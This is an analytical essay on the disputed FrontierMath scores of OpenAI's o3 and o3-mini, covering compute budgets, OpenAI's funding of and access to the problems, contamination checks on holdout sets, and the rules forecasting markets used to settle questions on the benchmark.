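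A scaffold can also lower a score by failing. When Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro, its scaffold's requests kept timing out, so staff ran the Tier 4 problems by hand on the ChatGPT website.

#### More test-time compute

The evidence for test-time compute is much more direct. Chen mentioned test-time compute when he announced the score. Glazer had the reasoning from OpenAI's high-scoring o3-mini run and described it as extremely long. The model held a kind of dialogue with itself, catching its errors and backtracking until it was confident of a solution.

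Epoch AI's test allowed much less. Epoch AI raised its token budget tenfold only in November 2025, so that spring o3 and o3-mini had about 100,000 tokens per problem, including everything they read.

How much could extra computing add? Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives some idea. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the base set 32 times and counted the problems it solved at least once in N attempts:

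| Attempts per problem | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share solved at least once | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |

A majority vote can only choose an answer that some attempt has found, so voting could not score higher than these figures. For GPT-5, 32 attempts could add at most 17 points, and each doubling adds less than the one before. Voting could therefore produce a gap as large as o3's only if it worked almost perfectly. o3-mini reached only 20% when any correct answer in eight attempts counted, so OpenAI probably reached 32% by letting the model reason for longer and use Python as well.

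Later products show the same pattern. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports that on Tier 4, GPT-5.2 scored 17% at its "xhigh" reasoning setting and GPT-5.2 Pro, which uses more computing on each answer, scored 31%. The difference is 7 of the 48 problems.

#### A different model

The clearest evidence that the released o3 was not the system OpenAI had shown in December comes from ARC-AGI-1, whose puzzles are easy for people and hard for AI. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation tested the preview for the December livestream and then the released version. OpenAI told the foundation that the two were different models. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists what had changed:

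- The released o3 could take images as input, while the preview handled only text.
- The level of test-time compute that the preview had used was not available in the released model.
- OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. It did not train the released model directly on the benchmark.
- OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and products.

The released o3 scored much lower on ARC-AGI than the preview version. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the preview scored 75.7% at its lower compute setting and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. The released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left that result off its leaderboard because the tasks that finished early tended to be easier.

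These figures do not carry over directly to FrontierMath. Training on ARC-AGI puzzles probably helped the preview on other ARC-AGI puzzles but did little for its performance on algebraic geometry problems. The change of model and the lower compute, however, apply to any test. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* reports that Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, also acknowledged the change of model. He said OpenAI had made the production model more cost-efficient and more useful in general, so its results could differ from those of the December demonstration.

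A difference in models could therefore explain some of the 9-point gap between OpenAI's two figures for o3. That explanation is much weaker for o3-mini, because OpenAI published the 32% figure in its announcement of that model's release.

#### 180 problems instead of 290

OpenAI almost certainly tested the o3 preview on fewer problems than the 290 Epoch AI used in its own 2025 tests. *o3, Oh My*, a round-up of reactions to the announcement, quotes a launch-day thread that names the benchmark as "FrontierMath 2024-11-26", which is Epoch AI's label for the version with 180 problems. The reported score doesn't match a whole number of right answers out of 180, since 45 would be 25.0% and 46 would be 25.6%. OpenAI may have averaged several runs or left out a few problems.

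The larger set was probably harder. In December 2024 the tiers made up about 25%, 50% and 25% of the problems. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* gives 20%, 40% and 40% for the full benchmark, so the share of research-level problems had grown. Suppose, to make the effect as large as possible, that the o3 preview solved nothing in Tier 3. Its 25.2% would then have come entirely from Tiers 1 and 2, whose combined share fell from 75% to 60%, and its score on the new mix would be

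$$25.2\% \times \frac{0.60}{0.75} \approx 20.2\%$$

The change in the mix of tiers could lower o3's score by at most about 5 points, and it would lower o3-mini's by less than 1. OpenAI's figures for o3-mini, 28% on Tier 3 and 32% overall, imply about 33% on the other two tiers, which gives 31% overall under the new weights.

This assumes that the new problems were no harder than the old ones within each tier. A second estimate doesn't need that assumption. If all 180 older problems stayed in the benchmark, a system that solved 45 of them would score at least 15.5% on 290 problems, even if it failed every new one. Epoch AI measured about 10%, so the change in problems cannot explain the whole gap, though it may well explain part of it.

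### Whether the reported score was sound

OpenAI can fairly say it disclosed the most important qualification. Chen mentioned the aggressive settings in the same sentence as the score, and the chart had a lower bar, which turned out to be close to Epoch AI's measurement of the released model. The system also seems to have submitted one answer per problem, which would mean that nobody used the solutions to pick correct answers from several attempts.

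In January 2025 Glazer said he personally believed that the o3 score was legitimate and that OpenAI had not trained on the problems, but that Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested the model independently. The reasoning behind o3-mini's answers also looks mathematical, though rather loose. In Epoch AI's *Beyond benchmark scores*, one mathematician called the model's thinking informal and imprecise, and another noted that it was "not afraid to compute and write code when needed".

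Scores that take a huge amount of computing are also worth publishing because they help people predict what cheaper models may soon be able to do. GPT-5, an ordinary product, passed 25% in August 2025, less than eight months after the o3 announcement, so o3's score was a roughly accurate preview of the next generation of products.

OpenAI reported the score for a system it called o3, but four months later it released a different, weaker system under that name. By OpenAI's own figures, the released o3 scored 15.8%. The comparison with the 2% record was also misleading, because the announced system had an enormous computing budget, while the earlier models had run once at normal settings. Viewers could not tell how much of the jump came from a better model and how much from using more computation on each answer.

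The o3-mini announcement is harder to defend. OpenAI was selling the model as its most cost-efficient one and quoted a score of over 32%, which customers could not reproduce. The announcement did not state how much computing the run used, but it did mention a Python tool, so readers could reasonably conclude that o3-mini with Python would solve a third of FrontierMath. Epoch AI tested roughly that setup and got 11%.

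Even experts misread the o3 score. After the announcement, Glazer expected o3 to easily win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and forecasters who answered the AI Digest survey also made forecasts that were too high. The press had a further reason for doubt because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of the problems. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal".

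Little evidence supports the accusation that the score was false. The complaint that it was not comparable with other scores is much stronger, and it matters more to forecasters because they need to know what kind of system will produce the next score.

### Comparisons since GPT-5

OpenAI's figures from August 2025 can be compared with Epoch AI's for the same models. All of the figures are for the base set, although OpenAI did not name the version in its table.

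| Model | OpenAI's figure | Epoch AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | over 32% (January 2025) | 11% |
| o3, as released | 15.8% | about 10% in April 2025, 18.7% at best |
| o4-mini | 15.4% | 15% to 19% |
| GPT-5 | 26.3% | 29% |

For GPT-5 the gap has closed. Epoch AI's figure is 2.7 points higher, which is about one standard error of a single score on 290 problems, so the two agree as well as anyone could expect. The same is true for o4-mini. The change was mostly in the kind of number that OpenAI published. In August it gave results for models that customers could use and named the one tool the models had.

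The record scores after GPT-5 came from Epoch AI's tests, often with the developer's help. xAI paid Epoch AI to evaluate Grok 4 in July 2025 and supplied computing credits. Epoch AI says there was no non-disclosure agreement and that it publishes all results, however well a model does. In 2026, Epoch AI had access to GPT-5.4 Pro before its release. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. After the o3 announcement, forecasters had waited nearly four months for an independent score.

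An independent score is not always the better estimate of what a model can do. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4 (1 of 48 problems), but 8 other problems ran into network errors or timeouts. Epoch AI generally counted these as wrong because it was in a hurry to publish. Grok 4 would have scored 19% if it had solved all 8, which is very unlikely, but its true score could easily have been a few points above 2%. Epoch AI's scores for OpenAI's models in early 2025 were probably also too low, because the token budget was tight.

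Developers' figures can also change after publication. OpenAI launched its flagship GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a table that included scores for other models. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared snapshots of the page. On one benchmark, the score listed for rival Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was 87.8% at 2:23 p.m., 78% by 5:17 p.m. and 83% the next day. The score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went from 83% to 80.5% and then back to 83%. A spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI always verifies results before publication and that adjustments between a draft and the final version are normal, but these changes came after the page was live.

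The benchmark was probably FrontierMath's Tier 4, because the corrected Tier 4 has 41 private problems and all of these percentages correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 41 (36, 32 and 34 for Fable 5.1, and 34 and 33 for GPT-5.6 Sol). If so, Fable 5.1's score changed by four problems in three hours, and a forecast question that relied on OpenAI's published table that afternoon could have resolved differently depending on when someone checked it.

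## OpenAI's funding of the benchmark and its access to the problems

OpenAI could run o3 on FrontierMath without Epoch AI's help, and report a score of 25.2%, because it had paid for the problems and had a copy of them with the solutions. The public did not know this when OpenAI announced the score, and neither did many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems. After it became public in January 2025, forecasters had to decide how much to trust a score on problems whose solutions OpenAI already had.

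### How the arrangement became public

The paper that introduced FrontierMath in November 2024 named no funder. On 20 December, a few hours before the o3 livestream, Epoch AI posted a fifth version with one new sentence: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the connection came to light only that day. Epoch AI did not specify the kind or amount of support, who owned the problems, or who could read them.

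In mid-January 2025 a writer on the forum LessWrong argued that Epoch AI had not told contributors about OpenAI's funding, and reported hearing second-hand that OpenAI had the problems and answers. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, replied in the comments that the lack of openness was a mistake and confirmed that OpenAI had a large part of the problems and solutions. He also disclosed a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on them. The press reported the story on 19 January, and by 24 January Epoch AI had published a fuller account on its website.

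AI Digest's forecasting survey closed on 20 January, so nearly everyone who answered it after the o3 announcement did so without knowing that OpenAI had the solutions.

### Who holds what

According to Epoch AI's January account, OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems, the core of the benchmark. It had the statements and solutions of all of them except a planned holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the statements. Epoch AI may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else. Epoch AI had approached several possible funders before it settled on OpenAI, and the investor Nat Friedman had paid for an earlier pilot.

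The holdout set did not yet exist when OpenAI announced o3. Besiroglu's first reply described it as though it did, but Elliot Glazer wrote on Reddit that "we're currently developing a hold-out dataset". Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model* quotes Glazer's plan, which he called "airtight". Epoch AI would pick the holdout problems at random from a larger batch it was about to add to FrontierMath, then test o3 with OpenAI having "zero prior exposure" to them.

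Epoch AI's January account promised less than that, because OpenAI would see the questions. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer concluded that Epoch AI would not let Glazer keep his promise and would only "go through the motions" of building a holdout set. His objection has some force, since a company that has the problem statements can hire mathematicians to solve them. Epoch AI had advertised $300 to $1,000 a problem for writing them, so OpenAI could easily afford to pay experts to solve 50.

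No holdout set can stay completely unseen for long, because OpenAI's models run on OpenAI's servers and every test sends the problem statements there. Epoch AI can sometimes avoid sending the statements to other developers. According to its evaluation notes, it tested DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model, on the servers of another company, Fireworks, for data security. With a closed model, it has to rely on the developer's promises about stored data. Withholding the solutions still prevents the simplest abuse, copying the answers.

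The arrangement for Tier 4, which OpenAI also commissioned, is stricter. Epoch AI gave the exact division of the private problems when it tested GPT-5.4 Pro in 2026:

| Private problems | Number | OpenAI has the statements | OpenAI has the solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3, open to OpenAI | 237 | Yes | Yes |
| Tiers 1–3, holdout | 53 | Yes | No |
| Tier 4, open to OpenAI | 28 | Yes | Yes |
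| Tier 4, holdout | 20 | No | No |

Epoch AI therefore did for Tier 4 roughly what Glazer had promised for the base set. The Tier 4 holdout has fewer problems than the base set's holdout but makes up a much larger share, 42% of Tier 4 compared with 18% of the base set. OpenAI still had exclusive access to a subset of the problems after the June 2026 correction, according to Epoch AI's page for the new version.

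### Training on the problems

Contamination occurs when test problems or answers reach a model's training or tuning. In its simplest form, a model is trained on the problems and solutions, and can then reproduce answers without being able to solve the problems.

Epoch AI relied on the verbal agreement as its safeguard. Readers of Besiroglu's reply urged him to get it in writing, and one offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. A contributor to the benchmark replied that even a written promise would not reassure them much, because nobody could check whether OpenAI had kept it, and people often train on test data without noticing. With a written contract, OpenAI would at least have had more to lose if a whistleblower had later exposed a breach.

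Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, was more specific than the agreement, saying that the company had not trained on FrontierMath, on anything derived from it or on any data aimed at it. He was confident because OpenAI had downloaded the benchmark long after freezing the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after picking the version of the model it would announce. Outsiders cannot verify that account, but the dates are consistent with it. Work on the problems seems to have started around September 2024, and OpenAI announced o3 in December, which left little time to train on them.

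The scores also suggest that OpenAI did not feed o3 the solutions. OpenAI had every solution to the set on which it tested o3, yet the model failed about three problems in four, and it would probably have done far better with them. It could still have picked up a few dozen answers, and a test on held-out problems is the natural way to check for that.

#### Results on the held-out problems

A contaminated model should do better on the problems whose solutions its developer had than on the others. Epoch AI has published this comparison for several OpenAI models. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least as large if both groups of problems were equally hard and OpenAI's access made no difference (Fisher's exact test for Tier 4, a normal approximation for Tiers 1–3).

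| Model and tier | Solved, solutions open to OpenAI | Solved, held out | Chance of such a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, Tier 4, either of two runs | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) | 0.2 |

All three models did better on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had never received than on the ones it had. Epoch AI concluded from GPT-5.2 Pro's result that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", which is right, since over-fitting would produce the opposite pattern. The most likely explanation is that the 20 held-out problems happen to be easier. The three results are not independent evidence, because the models were tested on the same 48 problems and tend to solve the same ones.

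If the held-out problems are easier, however, the test is weaker than it looks. Suppose an uncontaminated model with GPT-5.4 Pro's ability would solve only 15% of the 28 problems that are not held out. GPT-5.4 Pro's actual 25% would then include two or three problems it solved only because of contamination, and the table would look the same. Splitting the score of a Google or Anthropic model the same way would settle this. If that model showed the same gap as OpenAI's, difficulty would explain it. Epoch AI's posts on the Tier 4 records give the split only for OpenAI's models.

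On Tiers 1–3 the gap runs in the direction that contamination would produce. GPT-5.4 Pro's score was 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. With 237 problems on one side and 53 on the other, the standard error of the difference at a score of 50% is

$$\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 \times \left(\frac{1}{237} + \frac{1}{53}\right)} \approx 7.6 \text{ points}$$

so the gap is well within what chance can produce, and Epoch AI does not treat it as significant.

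Difficulty probably explains some of it too. Glazer had said that the holdout problems would come from a batch that Epoch AI was adding. As the base set grew from 180 problems to its full size, the share of research-level problems rose from about 25% to 40%. If Epoch AI kept all the old problems and their labels, roughly six in ten of the new ones were research-level, and a random draw from that batch would be considerably harder than the rest of the set.

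The holdout set is also so small that a gap between the scores on the open and holdout problems would stand out only if it reached about 15 points, or two standard errors. If a model can solve 42% of the problems by itself and has also memorised a fraction c of the open ones, whether or not it could solve them, its score on the open problems is 42% + c × 58%. A 15-point gap then requires c to be about 26%. The test would therefore detect a model that had memorised a quarter of the open problems' solutions, but would usually miss one that had memorised a tenth.

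#### Comparison with other developers' models

OpenAI's models mostly did not do far better on FrontierMath than their rivals, which makes the company's exclusive access less suspicious. When Epoch AI manually ran the most compute-intensive products on Tier 4 in October 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by one problem. Google's Gemini 3 Pro later scored 38% on the base set, compared with 29% for the earlier GPT-5, although Google had none of the solutions.

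The models also tend to solve the same problems. Epoch AI sorted its collection of past runs into six groups and found that 140 of the 165 base-set problems that any model had ever solved appeared in at least two groups. In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other group had. A model that had memorised answers should be able to solve a set of problems that no other model can. The check is imperfect because three of the six groups consist entirely of OpenAI's models and two others include some.

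ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and uses a computer, solved 14 problems that no other system had. OpenAI carried out the 16 runs itself, and Epoch AI graded the answers. Epoch AI attributes the extra solutions to web search, which no other group had and which should help with problems that rest on obscure published results. That is plausible, but a sceptic could reasonably ask how many of the 14 were among the 53 held-out problems, a figure Epoch AI's article does not give. If the advantage came from search, about 18% of the 14, or two or three, should be held-out problems.

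By September 2026, OpenAI's access to solutions mattered much less for Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for that model, which means one mistake on the 41 private problems of the corrected tier. Epoch AI removed seven private problems in the correction, so at least 13 of the original 20 held-out problems must remain, if the division between open and held-out problems carried over. The model must then have solved at least 12 of them, which access to solutions cannot explain.

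### Using the problems to choose between models

A developer can raise its model's score on a test set without training on the problems. It can run several versions of the model on them and keep the one that does best, or use the scores to decide which training method to develop further. Either choice favours whatever happens to suit those particular problems, so the final score is higher than the same model would get on new problems.

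To estimate an upper limit on this effect, suppose ten versions have equal ability, each with a true score of 25%, and their scores vary independently. On 180 problems the standard error is 3.2 points, and the best of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The highest-scoring version would therefore score about 30%, or 5 points too high. The real effect would be smaller, because versions of the same model mostly succeed and fail on the same problems, so their scores vary less than independent draws would. A 5-point effect is well below the 15 points that the holdout set could detect on the base tiers.

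The only evidence that OpenAI did this is a second-hand remark in the LessWrong post, whose writer had heard that the company used the problems for validation, as this sort of testing is usually called. McAleese denied it, saying that OpenAI had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". The writer accepted that, if this was true, passing on the rumour had been wrong.

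McAleese's denial covers only o1 and o3, and OpenAI has released many models since. It also covers the choice of model but not of test settings. OpenAI reported o3's score in an unusually expensive mode, and his statement would still be true if the company had tried several modes on FrontierMath and reported only the best result.

The verbal agreement does not help either, because it covers only training, as Besiroglu described it. Several LessWrong commenters thought this left out the more important use, which is testing models during development. Epoch AI tests finished models and gives the developer one number for each, whereas a company that owns the problems can test dozens of small experimental models a week and keep whatever raises the score. McAleese had attributed OpenAI's restraint to the great value of hard, uncontaminated benchmarks. The LessWrong poster replied that it was difficult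 to think of a very valuable use for such a benchmark that didn't involve guiding development in some way.

### What the contributors knew

The contributors had grounds for complaint even if OpenAI never opened the files. Epoch AI had asked them to sign non-disclosure agreements and to keep their problems off email and shared online editors, so that no AI company could get hold of them. The Decoder, citing a LessWrong post, reports that most of them believed the problems would stay private and that only Epoch AI would use them. In fact, Epoch AI was giving the problems to OpenAI under contract.

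Carina Hong, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Stanford, said on X that six mathematicians who had contributed significantly had confirmed to her that they did not know OpenAI would have exclusive access. She said most of them were "not sure they would have contributed had they known" (TechCrunch, *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI*, 2025). Six of more than 60 contributors is a small and probably not random sample, so it doesn't show how common this view was.

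Contributors had different reasons for objecting. Some would accept modest pay from a non-profit research group but would expect more from OpenAI. Others had hoped that a difficult test would give early warning of dangerous capabilities, and thought they had helped a developer improve its systems faster. Some commenters on LessWrong answered that OpenAI already had plenty of hard problems and that the public gained more from an honest measure of progress than it lost from any acceleration. Those are reasons to think the benchmark was worth building, but the contributors objected that they had not been able to weigh that question for themselves.

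Epoch AI admitted fault at once but gave two conflicting accounts of what it could disclose. Besiroglu first said that the contract "specifically prevented us from disclosing information about the funding source" and OpenAI's access to the data. Epoch AI later said that the agreement did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and that it needed OpenAI's permission only to name the company in public. It had asked for that permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before the o3 announcement.

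The two statements can both be true if "funding source" meant OpenAI's name. Besiroglu's reply supports this reading, because he also wrote that Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians about funding from an AI laboratory without naming it. In that case, the contract explains why Epoch AI did not name OpenAI to contributors, but it does not excuse leaving many of them unaware that any AI company was paying. It is less clear whether Epoch AI could have told them privately that the sponsor would receive the solutions. Besiroglu's reply implies that it could not, and the later account does not address this.

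Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they start, and to contact existing contributors individually. It now says near the top of its project page that OpenAI supports FrontierMath.

### Contamination clauses in forecast questions

Manifold's market on the best score of 2025 lets the resolver lower or reject a score if test problems have leaked into a model's training. To apply that rule to OpenAI, someone would have to show that it trained on the problems, not just that it had access to them, and the only direct evidence would be in OpenAI's own records. The rule does not cover choosing between models by their FrontierMath scores or keeping the funding secret.

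Later tests produced cases that are hard to classify under such a clause. One of the Tier 4 problems that GPT-5.4 Pro solved had not been solved by any earlier model. In a preliminary analysis, Epoch AI found that the model had apparently located a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. The solution counts because neither the problem nor its answer had leaked, and Epoch AI allows models to look up mathematical papers. A trader who interpreted "unfair advantage" more broadly might have argued that it should not count.

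The dispute had little effect on how two other Manifold markets were settled. *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* resolved Yes on 31 January 2025, the day OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini. *Will an AI score over 30% on FrontierMath Benchmark in 2025* resolved Yes on 20 February. The only published score above 30% at that time was OpenAI's own, on problems whose solutions it held. Less than two weeks before the first resolution, Epoch AI had announced that it was still finishing the holdout set, but neither market's resolver waited for it. Epoch AI later measured 11% for o3-mini.

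The early settlement did not change who won. Gemini 3 Pro passed 30% in Epoch AI's own test before the end of the year, and Google had no access to the solutions, so a strict resolver would have paid out the same bets some months later. No FrontierMath question appears to have settled differently because of contamination. However, a trader who sold Yes shares in late January, expecting the access dispute to delay the result, would have lost money that they might have had time to recover if the resolver had waited.

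Manifold's market *Will o3 perform as well on the FrontierMath holdout dataset* would resolve Yes if o3 scored between 20% and 30% on the holdout set. It would resolve No if o3 scored outside that range, if OpenAI refused the test, or if Epoch AI did not finish it by 31 December 2024. That date had already passed when the dispute began, and traders assumed the question's writer had meant 2025. In March 2025, Yes was trading at 59%.

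That price was high, because a system that could truly solve 25% of such problems would score between 20% and 30% on a set as small as 50 only about two times in three. Traders at 59% were therefore close to certain that o3's score was sound and that the test would go ahead on time. In April, Epoch AI ran o3 on the whole private set and got about 10%. Epoch AI seems never to have published a separate holdout score for o3, so there was no number to which the market's criteria could be applied.

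A No resolution would not have shown that OpenAI had cheated, either, because the o3 it released in April was weaker than the one it had tested in December. Isolating the effect of OpenAI's access would have required comparing one model's scores on open and held-out problems in the same run.

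## Rules on which systems and whose numbers count

By the spring of 2025, OpenAI and Epoch AI had published very different scores for the same models, and AI Digest needed a way to choose between them to settle its survey. Its rules accept a developer's own figure if the system meets certain conditions. The hardest condition to check is that the system's computing must cost no more than the wages of a person doing the task equally well. OpenAI had not disclosed what o3's FrontierMath run cost.

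Eli Lifland was in charge of resolving the survey's questions and chose its scoring method. He stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason, according to the AI Futures Project, where he works.

### AI Digest's conditions

Manifold copied AI Digest's rules into its markets and left AI Digest to interpret them. In the comments on Manifold's first market, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, the trader Eric Neyman asked what would happen if AI Digest accepted a score that its own rules excluded. Lifland replied that he believed Manifold was "completely deferring" to AI Digest.

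The rules let a system use tools, scaffolds and any other technique while answering, as long as it costs no more than the human baseliners, the people whose results serve as the comparison, and has no systematic unfair advantage over them.

Mathematicians can use computers, so it would make little sense to stop an AI system from running Python. Internet access is fair only if the people it is compared with had it too. To apply this condition, a resolver has to know what tools each side had, but at first there was no human group to compare with. The survey's notes on human performance, which Binksmith and colleagues reproduce, contain only the opinions of the three Fields medallists and Evan Chen on how hard the problems were.

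Epoch AI later ran a competition at MIT for about forty exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject experts. Eight teams had 4.5 hours and internet access to solve 23 questions. OpenAI's o4-mini, at medium reasoning effort, did better than the average team but worse than all the teams combined. If these teams count as the baseliners, an AI system that searches the web has no unfair advantage, because the teams could use the internet too.

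The ban on pass@k comes from the same condition, since a mathematician at work has no automatic grader to pick out the right answer from several. The ban makes a big difference on FrontierMath, where models had collectively solved 57% of the problems at least once by October 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is about twice the share solved in the best single run.

AI Digest decided benchmark by benchmark whether to accept the best of several attempts. OpenAI had reported 71.7% for the o3 preview on SWE-bench Verified, and people who answered the survey after the o3 announcement saw that figure as the current record. By May 2025 AI Digest had rejected the figure because it was the best of five attempts, and software engineers normally can't see the hidden tests that would tell them which attempt was best. But on RE-Bench it accepted the best of 128 half-hour attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.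 The human results it quoted for RE-Bench also include a result that was the best of eight attempts.

Lifland thought majority voting was acceptable because people also try several techniques before settling on an answer. His one condition was that the system cost no more than a human would. In practice, this is the only limit on how many attempts a system may make before it submits.

Without a cost limit, a developer could raise its score by spending more on each problem, and a high score would no longer suggest that the system could do the work economically. Checking the limit requires knowing the cost of the system and the cost of equally good human work. Both are available for RE-Bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attempts scored 0.61 for about $1,300, while the median engineer scored 0.66 in eight hours for about $1,500, so AI Digest ruled that Claude qualified. AI Digest had neither figure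 for FrontierMath.

### Lifland's estimate for o3

After the o3 announcement, Neyman asked Lifland how he would settle the question if it closed on 31 December 2024. Neyman's own guess was 5–10%, which contained the darker part of OpenAI's bar. Lifland said he would first ask Epoch AI and OpenAI for more information. If it didn't arrive in time, he would estimate the highest score o3 could have reached within the human budget. He tried this twice, using the same human costs each time.

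| Cost per problem | At a score of 8% | At a score of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| o3, first guess | $20 | $10,000 |
| o3, revised guess | $7 | $1,200 |
| People | $200 | $1,000 |

Lifland read the two scores off the darker and lighter parts of OpenAI's bar. For o3's costs, he relied on a post in which an Epoch AI employee suggested that spending on FrontierMath was of the same order of magnitude as on ARC-AGI. On ARC-AGI, o3 had cost about $20 per task at its low setting and $3,500 at its high setting. Lifland raised the higher figure to $10,000 because FrontierMath problems are harder. He kept the lower figure at $20 because he thought the darker part of the bar probably showed single attempts.

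Lifland assumed that a graduate student would need about four hours for a problem at the 8th percentile of difficulty and about three days for one at the 25th percentile. Getting a score of 25% from people therefore requires a budget of about $1,000 per problem. He applied that budget to every problem in the set, including those that people would fail to solve.

He then drew a straight line between each pair of points, with cost on a logarithmic scale, and looked for the crossing. Let t be the fraction of the way from 8% to 25%, so that the score is 8 + 17t. As t goes from 0 to 1, o3's cost grows 500-fold and the human cost fivefold. The two are equal when

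$$20 \times 500^{t} = 200 \times 5^{t} \quad\Rightarrow\quad 100^{t} = 10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The lines cross at a score of 16.5% and a cost of 200 × √5, or about $450 per problem. Beyond that point o3 costs more than a person. Lifland answered roughly 16% and said his confidence was low.

He soon changed his mind, because he decided that the Epoch AI employee, Tamay Besiroglu, had probably meant total spending. On ARC-AGI the totals were $2,000 and $350,000. Spread over about 300 problems, they come to roughly $7 and $1,200 each, the figures in Lifland's revised guess. He also dropped the increase for harder problems. The equation becomes

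$$7 \times \left(\frac{1200}{7}\right)^{t} = 200 \times 5^{t} \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\ln(200/7)}{\ln(1200/35)} \approx 0.948$$

which gives a score of 24.1% at about $920 per problem. AI Digest put this 24% into the survey's notes as o3's score, so the figure that later respondents started from came out of Lifland's calculation. With his first guess, they would have seen 16%. Neyman's guess and Lifland's two answers also fall into three different bands of Manifold's first market: 5–10%, 10–20% and 20–30%.

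#### How much the answer depends on the guesses

The crossing depends on how many times cheaper o3 is than a person at 8% and how many times more expensive it is at 25%. In the first guess both ratios are 10, so the lines cross exactly halfway. In the revised guess o3 is about 29 times cheaper at 8% and only 1.2 times more expensive at 25%. The table keeps the revised $7 and the human costs, and changes only what OpenAI spent at the high setting.

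| o3's cost per problem at 25% | Highest score within the human budget |
|---|---|
| $1,000 or less | 25% |
| $1,200 | 24.1% |
| $3,500 | 20.4% |
| $10,000 | 18.1% |
| $100,000 | 15.2% |

If the cost is above about $4,000 per problem, the answer drops into the 10–20% band. That threshold is only a little over three times Lifland's revised figure, and an order-of-magnitude estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of three.

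These figures also depend on the number of problems. OpenAI probably ran o3 on the older set of 180 problems, in which case the same totals would come to about $11 and $1,940 per problem, and the lines would cross at 21.8%.

Lifland's rounding of human costs also affects the result. Paying $200 for four hours implies a wage of $50 an hour. At that wage, three eight-hour days cost $1,200, which equals the revised guess of o3's cost at 25%, so the full 25% would count.

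The straight line for o3 is a guess too. Across Epoch AI's 32 runs of GPT-5, the share of problems solved at least once rose from 29% to 46%. That is also a rise of 17 points, but about 12 of them came in the first half of the range, measured in doublings of the number of runs. If o3's score had risen with cost in the same way, Lifland's first set of costs would have given about 21.5% instead of 16.5%. The choice of a straight line therefore mattered nearly as much as the costs.

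AI Digest wrote out the method in full for its 2026 survey, and the text appears in Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*. AI Digest calls the condition "human cost parity" and adds extra costs, such as GPU rental, to both the human and AI totals. The resolver ranks the problems by how much it would cost people to solve them. If the system solves N% of the problems, the resolver adds up the costs of the cheapest N%, plus the highest cost in that group once for each problem the system failed.

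Applied to Lifland's figures for people, and extending his line below 8%, the cheapest quarter of the problems cost about $380 each on average. For a set of 100 problems, the human total is

$$25 \times 380 + 75 \times 1000 = 84{,}500$$

dollars, or about $850 per problem instead of $1,000. The revised answer for o3 falls from about 24% to about 23%. The 2026 rules name Lifland as the final judge. They also let the resolver count a model released in 2026 that someone tests only after the end of the year.

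### The early close on o3-mini's 32%

On 31 January 2025 OpenAI reported that o3-mini had solved over 32% of the problems. Manifold then settled its first market on the top band, 30–100%, although the question ran to the end of the year. A best score can't go down, so closing early is safe if the score is valid, but AI Digest had not confirmed that this score was valid.

Two traders argued about this later in the year, in the comments on the replacement market, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*. One, who goes by Bayesian and runs several FrontierMath markets, defended the early close. He pointed out that the resolution source was AI Digest, whose rules allow any scaffold. He argued that Epoch AI's scaffold, which follows a single line of reasoning, might be weaker than the laboratories' own, and that OpenAI could have run many copies of o3-mini and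 combined their work without seeing the solutions. He admitted that if AI Digest rejected the 32%, Manifold would probably have to reopen the old market.

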